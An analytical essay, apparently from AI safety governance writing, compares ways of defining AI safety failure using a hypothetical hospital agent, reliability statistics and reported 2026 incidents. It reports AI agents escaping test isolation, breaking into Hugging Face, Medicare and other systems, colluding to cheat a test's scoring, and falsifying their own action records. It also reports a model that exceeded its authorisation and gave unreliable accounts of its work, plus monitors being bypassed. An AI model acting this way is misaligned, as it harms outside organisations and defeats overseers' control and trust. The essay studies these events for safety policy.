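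The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. A company that signs its safety chapter must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the risks from its model are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or something else materially undermines the justification. Examples include new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. If the company plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before release.

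This is close to the American nuclear rule for planned changes. For unplanned changes, the code mainly requires the company to reassess the risk and update its report within a reasonable time. Under a scope-limited definition, the company would also have to treat the model's continued operation as a failure in the meantime, unless it returned the model to conditions it had analysed.

Developers could detect some unplanned changes with a dynamic safety case, which they keep linked to data from the running system. Engineers first developed the idea for other industries, and *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts it using methods from self-driving vehicles. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case and set a threshold for each indicator. For instance, they might claim that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack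 because it succeeds on fewer than 10% of related test tasks. If a new way of prompting the model raises its success rate to 15%, software flags the claim and the parts of the argument that depend on it, and people then decide what to do.

A dynamic safety case could make reassessment much faster, but developers are unlikely to monitor an assumption they take for granted, such as the isolation of a test environment, which several companies got wrong in 2026. The argument could also become too easy to revise. If a developer updates the safety case every time an indicator crosses its threshold, the case may end up describing whatever the system now does. The developer should have to justify the new claim before the system continues, as a nuclear plant's owner must before making a change.

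### What GPT-6.1 Astra was allowed to do

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

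"Scope" in this statement means authorised scope, the actions that a user or developer has permitted. Analysed scope is the set of conditions that a safety case covers. The hospital's agent could leave either one without leaving the other:

| | Analysed | Not analysed |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The agent books an appointment at a clinic that staff included in their tests | Staff tell the agent to book appointments at a new clinic with different rules |
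| **Not authorised** | The agent tries to open the wrong patient's record, and access controls block it as planned | The agent sends a patient's message to an outside translation service that nobody had considered |

At the new clinic, the agent follows its instructions and the hospital makes the mistake. In the wrong-record case, the agent misbehaves in a way the hospital expected, and the hospital's safeguards work. A hospital that checked only for disobedience would miss the problem at the new clinic.

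OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authorised scope in the company's own tests. This was a bad result under the conditions OpenAI analysed, not a departure from them, so the decision is weak evidence for scope-limited definitions as such. But it supports Koopman and Widen's point about enforcement. If a model might ignore the limits that users set, the developer needs something other than the model's own judgement to keep it within them.

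The tests also revealed a trade-off between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the same trade-off. Robotaxi developers face a similar one, since cars may hit fire engines if they keep going but block them if they stop too readily.

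### Can a developer shrink the scope to nothing?

The main objection to scope-limited definitions is that a general-purpose model has no natural boundary. A reactor has a fixed set of pumps and pipes, whereas people can ask a chatbot about anything. The developer therefore has to draw the boundary, and can draw it so tightly that the safety claim means nothing. For example, the developer might claim that its model is safe when people use it as intended, and then treat every accident as misuse.

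Koopman and Widen describe a similar case with cars, in which a driving system has been involved in repeated collisions, several of them fatal, with stopped and crossing vehicles. The manufacturer says it designed the system on the understanding that drivers would avoid such situations, yet the crashes continue. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also gives people writing a safety case some latitude to define "safe" for themselves, although it lists many unusual conditions to consider.

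A developer that treats the scope's boundary as a disclaimer can reduce its responsibility by narrowing the scope. But if every departure from the scope counts as a failure, narrowing it leads to more failures. Under that rule, a company that promised safety only for users who follow its terms of service would probably fail on the first day, because some users would break them. It would do better to analyse how people actually use the product and widen the scope to match.

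This incentive works only if somebody can detect departures from the analysed conditions. Nobody can observe whether a user means well, so a reviewer should reject "well-intentioned users" as a boundary. Developers can check the model's version, its tools, its permissions, who has an account and how many tasks it performs. These conditions make a usable boundary even for a general-purpose model, because they limit what the model can affect.

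The items on the list do not limit what people ask, so the objection still largely applies to a public chatbot. Users could find a dangerous new kind of question even if the developer kept every item unchanged. Like the bus with a pivot, this would be an unknown hazard inside the declared limits. Under a scope-limited definition, the resulting harm would count as a failure only if the developer had also set a limit or prohibited the outcome.

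### Where the hospital agent must stop

The hospital agent has a narrower job than a chatbot, so a boundary suits it better. The hospital could add a third clause:

> This safety case covers only the model version, tools, permissions, clinics and languages listed in its annex, at up to 1.2 million tasks a month. It expires after 12 months. (1) Before anyone changes a listed item, the hospital must record whether the change could make a known failure more likely or more harmful, or make a new kind of failure possible. Unless the answer is clearly no, the safety board must approve the change first. (2) If a task falls outside the list, software separate from the agent must stop the task and pass it to a member of staff. Staff must look at any patient's message within five minutes. (3) If the agent continues outside the list, that counts as a failure, whether or not it harms anyone. Staff must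 suspend the function concerned and tell the safety board within eight hours of first suspecting the failure.

Passing on a task is not a failure, because the agent has stayed within its limits. The eight-hour reporting period starts at the first suspicion, so that a slow investigation can't delay the report. The hospital should list only the conditions its safety argument depends on, to avoid the many trivial reports the NRC received. It also sets the maximum volume 20% above the expected one million tasks, so that a busy month does not count as a failure.

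Under this clause, the supplier's overnight change of model would count as a failure as soon as the agent handled its first task the next morning. The hospital would need a contract requiring the supplier to give notice, and software that checked the version before each task.

Every condition the hospital leaves out also creates work for its staff. If patients send 400,000 messages a month and 2% are in languages that are not on the list, staff would have to answer 8,000 messages themselves. At three minutes each, that is 400 hours a month, or the work of two and a half full-time employees. The hospital could save most of that time by testing the agent in the most common of those languages and adding them to the list. That saving is a better reason to widen the scope than a supplier's assurance that the agent speaks those languages.

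Some dangers would remain inside the boundary. A patient might describe chest pain in a listed language but use a slang term that was not in any of the tests. The software would detect nothing unusual and let the agent answer. If the agent misunderstood and the patient died, the hospital would not have broken this clause, but the death would count towards its limit on serious harm.

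## Whether a limit or a "never" can be shown to hold

Before deploying the agent, the hospital needs evidence that all three clauses will hold. The obvious evidence is a test in which the agent does many tasks and nothing goes wrong. The more tasks the test includes, the stronger the evidence.

### Three million tasks without a failure

Suppose each task fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tasks in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and the agent performs one million tasks in a month, the expected number of failures that month is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

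A tester can use the same formula to interpret a clean record. If *p* were high, a long run of successes would be unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of *p* at which the run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. To show that the agent fails no more than once per million tasks, the hospital needs about three million tasks without a failure. An agent that just met this standard would fail the test 95% of the time, and one with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail it about a quarter of the time.

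The limits in the hospital's own clause are much stricter:

| Claim | Clean record needed | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure per million tasks | 3 million tasks | 3 months |
| At most 0.1 serious harms a year among all patients | 360 million tasks | 30 years |
| At most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of serious harm for each of 2,000 exposed patients | 300,000 patient-years | 150 years |

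It also takes a long time to show that a system exceeds a limit this low. If the true rate is exactly 0.1 serious harms a year, there is a 10% chance of at least one in the first year, so the supplier could call the first injury bad luck. A second injury that year would be harder to blame on luck, because the chance of two or more is only 0.5%.

### A million years of testing

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this problem for software that controls aircraft and other machines on which lives depend. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement in the same range as the aviation target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testers would wait about 114,000 years for one failure with ten copies, and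 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They then asked whether developers could do better by fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 1 in 1,000 over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

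Another idea is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once per million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times per trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Testers also can't measure this overlap in very reliable software, since they could run it for a century without seeing a joint failure.

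Butler and Finelli concluded that developers must either accept a requirement modest enough to test or give up proving reliability by experiment. Other specialists have mostly agreed that the most extreme reliability claims can't be supported. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels can be justified scientifically, and Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and that doing so helps to show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but he doubts that it is practical in every case.

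Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The hospital agent partly fits this exception, because the supplier could run simulated tasks on many computers at once and might finish 360 million tasks in weeks. But somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, and at one minute per answer that would take six million hours, or more than 3,000 years of full-time work.

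### Failures that arrive together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent and that *p* stays the same. Neither assumption fits an AI agent. Every copy of the agent runs the same model, so a phrase that makes one copy fail will probably make them all fail, and one faulty software edit can cause a hundred tasks to fail. Suppose all failures arrive in batches of 100. An average of one failure per million tasks then means one batch per 100 million tasks. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in any month. The true chance is 1%, but a month with any failures would have 100 of them. A record of three million clean tasks proves very little here, because an agent exactly at the limit would have a 97% chance of producing one, and the hospital would need 300 million clean tasks instead.

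Correlation also makes it unreliable to measure each stage separately and multiply the results, which is the usual shortcut. The earlier estimate for dosage labels assumed that one edit in 500 is wrong and that pharmacists miss one wrong edit in 100. Testers could check both figures with a few thousand trials. But if they tested the pharmacists on random mistakes, and the agent mostly makes plausible ones, the pharmacists might miss one in ten of the agent's mistakes. Expected harm from label edits would then rise from 0.1 to 1 a year, ten times the allowance for everything the agent does.

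Test results may also not show how often an agent tries to exceed its limits. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure loss of control after a fixed number of steps, which doesn't give the risk per attempt. Suppose two agents each breach their limits in about 5% of test runs. One makes a single attempt per run with a 5% chance of success, and the other makes ten attempts with a 0.5% chance each. If the hospital allowed twice as many steps, the first agent might still breach its limits in 5% of runs, but the second would do so in nearly 10%.

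The formula also overstates the danger from a system if its developer would withdraw it after its first competent attempt to cause a catastrophe. If the developer instead repairs the system and keeps using it, the repaired system is a different one, and the developer can't simply add the old system's clean record to the new one's.

The last problem is rare inputs. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that are rare enough for testers to miss but common enough to turn up in use. If such an input occurs once in 10 million tasks, a test of three million tasks has a 26% chance of including it, while a year of ordinary use has a 70% chance. Users who deliberately search for such inputs may also put in far more effort than the testers did. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which would make good test results weak evidence of how it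 behaves in use.

### Asking experts for a number

When testing can't supply a probability, researchers can ask experts for one. Many analyses of catastrophic AI risk don't give a probability at all. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), they typically express uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios, which makes them difficult to use for setting a limit.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by highly capable institutions. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The researchers estimated these figures for attackers without AI, using incident data and expert review. They then asked how the figures would change if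 attackers had an AI model that could complete a given benchmark task.

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their disagreements and answered again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Each round could require 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other scenarios the researchers used an AI model to simulate five different experts. A computer then sampled repeatedly from the estimates to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

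In the models, the AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, losses appeared to fall, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the costliest outcomes. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in a model were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

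Even the human estimates had such a long tail that a few extreme possibilities largely determined the average, which lay above the middle half of the distribution. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes four checks on the simulated experts, none of which compares their estimates with real attacks.

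*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data. Estimates of biological risk depend mainly on judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities. A separate risk model, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that certain advances in AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI's summary of that report gives 0.1% and 0.6%. Neither pair is obviously wrong, but a regulator with a limit of 0.8% would reach opposite decisions depending on which pair it used.

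The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares one set of forecasts with the results of an experiment. The median forecaster expected 27% of participants with access to AI models to complete three core laboratory tasks, but only 5% did, compared with 7% of participants who had only the internet. Forecasters with a strong general record were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about how dangerous current models are. It is better evidence about expert judgement, because the median forecast was about five times the actual result on a question that could be checked within months.

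Estimates for catastrophes in general vary even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts thought that if current practices continued, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, but it does not allow for the whole panel being wrong.

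Forecasting tournaments had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap may come from the definitions. One tournament required 800 million deaths, whereas the panel counted either one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the loss threshold is far easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues present their figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Still, a developer whose limit was 0.1% could pass or fail depending on whom it asked and how it worded the question.

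### How sure the argument has to be

An estimate in a safety case is only as good as the argument for it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the claim is true. A developer could claim that its system poses no cyber risk at all, which amounts to a "never", but have relatively little confidence in the argument. It could have more confidence in a claim that harm above a certain number of lives or dollars has at most a stated probability, although changing the claim would not make the system safer.

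One small part of a published safety case is the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument for this claim has seven components, all of which must be true. If they are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each, which came to only 20% with some illustrative figures. For 95% confidence overall, the developer needs 99.3% in every component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. An argument with 100 components would need 99.95% in each. One of the seven is a prediction that executives will switch off their own product within a day, whatever the consequences for them, and it is hard to imagine anyone being 99.3% sure of that.

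The remaining doubt about the argument can add more to the expected harm than the estimate does. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in its argument that the agent causes 0.1 serious harms a year, but the true figure is 10 if the argument is wrong. The expected number is then about 0.6 a year, six times the limit. About 0.5 of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so a more precise estimate would not help.

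Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might show that a limit holds. Two arguments with 90% confidence each would leave only 1% doubt if their errors were independent. But if both relied on the same test data, they could fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

### Evidence for a "never"

No number of trials without a failure can establish that the failure will never happen. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 label edits a year, and in the first year the pharmacy prints no unapproved label. By the rule of three, the hospital can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 edits, which still allows for three unapproved labels a year.

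The barrier can provide better evidence. A short program could refuse to print a label unless a pharmacist had approved that exact version. Engineers can read the whole program and perhaps prove mathematically that it meets its specification, which nobody can do for a large AI model. The hospital then doesn't need to know how often the agent makes an unapproved edit, or why. Weapon designers similarly relied on passive barriers to meet the Walske criteria.

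The barrier moves the uncertainty to the specification and to everything around the program. For example, an engineer might have overlooked a backup printer or a technician's override. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can establish whether formal verification (mathematical proof) is more effective than other methods at very low failure rates, so the choice has to rest on reasoning. Even so, the hospital has a better chance of finding a second route to the printer than of collecting 30 years of data.

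Some prohibited states have no barrier of this kind. The hospital's clause also forbids the agent from trying to change its own permissions, and the evidence that it hasn't tried depends on a monitor. If the monitor catches half of all attempts, a clean log of *n* tasks supports an upper bound no tighter than 6/*n* on the rate of attempts. Testers can measure the catch rate only for methods they already know about. Barrett and colleagues describe the same difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack, where developers rely on monitoring because they can't predict the attack, and for the same reason can't be sure that the monitoring will detect it.

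### Evidence for a boundary

A scope boundary is the easiest of the three to check, because software can compare the running system with the list in the safety case. The comparison removes much of the doubt about whether the hospital tested the system it is now running.

It also determines which trials the hospital can count together. If the supplier updated the model every week, each version would complete about 230,000 tasks, and even with no failures, the hospital could show only that the version fails less than 13 times per million tasks. To show a rate of no more than one failure per million from live use, the hospital would have to keep the same version for at least three months, or find a good argument that successive versions are similar enough to combine their records.

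It is then uncertain whether the list includes the right items. Barrett and colleagues propose the term "contextual doubt" for outside factors that affect safety but are not under the developer's control, and relate it to the operational design domain. During a flu epidemic, for example, patients might send the hospital's agent many more messages about breathing problems than the tests included. The model, tools, permissions, clinics and languages would all still match the list.

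## How the three definitions classify AI incidents of 2026

So far the hospital has applied its clauses only to imagined failures. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Three of these cases have enough public detail to compare the definitions on real events. All three happened in the developers' own tests, not in products in customer use.

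### Three break-ins

In July OpenAI tested how well several models could hack. It ran them in an environment cut off from the internet and switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Independent researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

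The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, but it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

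The second case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending online when a Medicare statistics website blocked its access to some information, but the agent got in anyway. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

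After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers and let the model break into a security company's systems.

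| Incident | Known damage | Severity threshold | Prohibited state: entering another organisation's systems without permission | Scope limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Credentials, some internal data and four code repositories taken | Not reached | Breached | Breached, because isolation failed |
| Medicare | Non-public files read and one test file written | Not reached | Breached | Unclear, because the agent was meant to be online |
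| Anthropic's tests | Credentials taken, a live database reached, and harmful software run on 15 computers | Not reached | Breached in all three cases | Breached before the models did anything |

### Far below a billion dollars

Nobody reported a death or an injury in any of these incidents. The accounts include no estimate of the cost of the damage, but even if each of the five organisations had spent $10 million on repairs, the total would be a twentieth of the $1 billion that damage must exceed under California's law. The law also does not add separate incidents together. OpenAI's threshold is higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

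Public lists of AI incidents have no such severity threshold. An automatically written entry in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classes the breach as direct harm to property. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare case although the agent is not known to have reached any personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both can be right, because Marles was judging the damage and Albanese the event, but a severity threshold accounts only for the damage.

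The damage is also a poor measure of what the agents could have done. At Hugging Face, they had administrator-level access to parts of a platform from which many other companies download software. The harm stayed small largely because the agents were looking for clues to a test score. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to determine whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances. The answer could also matter for a severity threshold, since California's definition covers foreseeable risks as well as past losses. A developer could conclude from the Hugging Face breach that a much larger loss had become foreseeable.

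A limit on frequency would have been easy to meet. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, so the company would have met a limit of one break-in per 10,000 runs. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of "billions" of runs, and at that scale a company could have thousands of break-ins and still report a rate of one in a million.

### Four ways to word the prohibition

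A prohibited state catches all three incidents only if the developer words it well. Someone drafting a rule in early 2026 might have chosen any of these:

| A model must never... | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| break out of an isolated environment | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| reach the internet in a test that should have no access | Breach | No breach | Breach |
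| knowingly enter another organisation's systems without permission | Breach | Probably a breach | Unclear |
| enter another organisation's systems without permission | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The first rule does not cover Anthropic's incidents because the connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. Neither the first rule nor the second applies to the Medicare agent, which had internet access for its task.

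The word "knowingly" in the third rule is the hardest to apply. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned that they were probably exceeding their task but went ahead. The Medicare agent had met several refusals, which suggests that it knew, but the published accounts don't quote its reasoning. Anthropic's three models each behaved differently. One recognised that its target was real but continued; in two of its four runs, it did so because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but dismissed the idea, partly because it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that they were staged. The third stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Reviewers can establish whether a model entered a system without permission much faster than they can agree on whether it "knew".

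A similar question is whether failed attempts count. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites had been "entirely normal" because it had obtained only public information. According to the later timeline in Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before it turned to Medicare. Under a rule that counts attempts, this would already have been a safety failure, and whoever received the alert could have stopped the agent before it reached Medicare.

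### Where the assumption of isolation failed, and where there was none

OpenAI assumed that its agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another during the hacking tests, and both assumptions were false. Anthropic's assumption was already false before its models issued any commands. Under a scope-limited definition, every run in the misconfigured environments was therefore a failure, including the many in which the model did nothing wrong.

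Staff could easily have found Anthropic's problem before the tests began by checking whether the machines could connect to the internet. Finding it in the results was much harder. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance.

The Medicare incident is the exception to the pattern. OpenAI had sent the agent onto the live internet, so there was no isolation that could have failed. The agent clearly exceeded what OpenAI had authorised. Whether it also left the conditions OpenAI had analysed depends on whether that analysis covered what the agent would do when a website refused a request. OpenAI does not appear to have published such an analysis, and without a written scope, the incident cannot be classified under a scope-limited definition.

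A more basic gap is that many safety cases for AI begin when a company deploys a model, so they would have covered none of these incidents. OpenAI's most active model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A developer whose safety case starts at release has to define separately what would count as failure during training and testing.

### Forty-six days' notice

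The biggest practical difference between the definitions is how early the events at OpenAI would have counted as a failure. Under the severity threshold, they never did. Under a rule against entering other companies' systems, the clearest breach came on 11 July, when the main attack on Hugging Face began. But agents in training had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, 46 days earlier, and agents had been leaving one another messages since mid-May.

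An internal team at OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent's activity, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June decision is easier to understand given that the agents' assignment was to hack. Suspicious activity is normal in such a test, and without a written rule the staff had to judge for themselves which activity went too far.

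A rule would not have been enough by itself. The leaders who dealt with a related security failure on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

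### What the developers had named, and what they changed

According to the technical report, OpenAI's controls on the test environment were meant to address unauthorised network activity, among other risks. That is close to a prohibited state, but OpenAI published this description only after the breach. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the policy in force at the time, did not define such a state either. An agent in a test could enter another company's servers without reaching the framework's threshold for severe harm, and measuring a model's hacking ability does not show whether it has done so. Anthropic's account likewise cites no earlier document in which the company had named such access as a failure. On this evidence, neither company had told the public beforehand that these events would be unacceptable, though both treated them that way afterwards, with OpenAI writing that the incident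 "should never have occurred".

Most of the changes that followed were to barriers and monitoring. OpenAI locked away the prototype and built stronger isolation for risky work. For models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and tests where they can use tools. It also promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and said it would monitor tests continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training.

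These measures address the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases better than the Medicare one. An agent whose job is to look things up online can't be isolated the way a hacking test can, so its developer needs a rule for what it should do when a website blocks its access. OpenAI's August plan included training models to stay within their permissions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. This is the right kind of remedy, although the company had yet to show that it works. OpenAI's later training guidelines and its ban on live internet access during frontier training came closer to naming outcomes in advance.

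### Did anyone have to tell California?

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

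The first three kinds require harm that none of the incidents is known to have caused, so the Californian officials whom GovAI cites seem right that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under them. The fourth kind is less clear. METR found that agents had extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read those records. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained small falsified passages. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption for tests may not apply. However, the falsified passages were mostly obvious trials, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The officials' view is defensible, but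 another reader of the same law could have disagreed.

The Medicare case and Anthropic's incidents do not appear to fit any of the four kinds. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within four days of starting its review. But OpenAI had documented the Medicare case by 12 August and did not email the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later, when it used a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Even if California's deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to California, not to the government whose server its agent had entered.

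### The price of a sensitive definition

A definition that catches these incidents will also catch much that doesn't matter. Suppose Anthropic had used a monitor that flagged all six bad runs but also flagged one harmless run in 1,000. The monitor would have raised about 147 alarms, 141 of them false. At half an hour each, staff would have spent about 70 hours dismissing the false alarms, a reasonable amount of work for a discovery of this importance. But at the same rate, a billion runs would produce a million false alarms and 500,000 hours of work, or about 250 years for one full-time employee. Staff who face that many false alarms will start to dismiss all alarms without looking, including the genuine ones.

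False alarms hindered Hugging Face during the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Stricter filtering might have stopped more attackers elsewhere, but here it obstructed the victim, and the company had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

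Strict definitions can also make companies less willing to look for breaches. Anthropic found its incidents through a voluntary review, and the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. METR admits that, while drafting its findings, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future. If every discovered breach counted as a failure and carried heavy penalties, the easiest way to comply would be to search fewer records. A company should therefore treat a breach as a reason to stop and investigate, and keep penalties mainly for concealing one.

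The company can avoid part of the burden by checking whether each test environment is isolated. It does this once per environment, not once per run, so the check produces few false alarms even when the company runs billions of tests. The monitor then has to catch only what happens after isolation fails, or in work where the agent is supposed to be online.

### Three cases chosen with hindsight

The comparison favours prohibited states partly because of how the cases were selected. All three are known because agents entered systems without permission, so a rule against unauthorised entry was bound to catch them. A harder test would be to write the rule now, have someone apply it to the next thousand alerts without knowing how they turned out, and count the incidents it misses and the harmless events it flags.

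The cases also cannot show how common such incidents are, because they come from two companies that searched their records and published what they found. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The damage figures depend heavily on the companies' own investigations, since the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the extent of the compromise. Every case is a digital break-in, so definitions that work well here could be useless for a model that gives bad medical advice or helps somebody make a weapon.

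But a single case can show that a definition can miss something important. OpenAI (2026) called the Hugging Face breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", and one of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". Yet the breach fell far below the severity threshold in OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI meant that threshold for catastrophes and none occurred, so theTHRESHOLD is not wrong because of this case. But a company that defines failure only by such a threshold would have had nothing to report in 2026.

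### A refused request at the hospital

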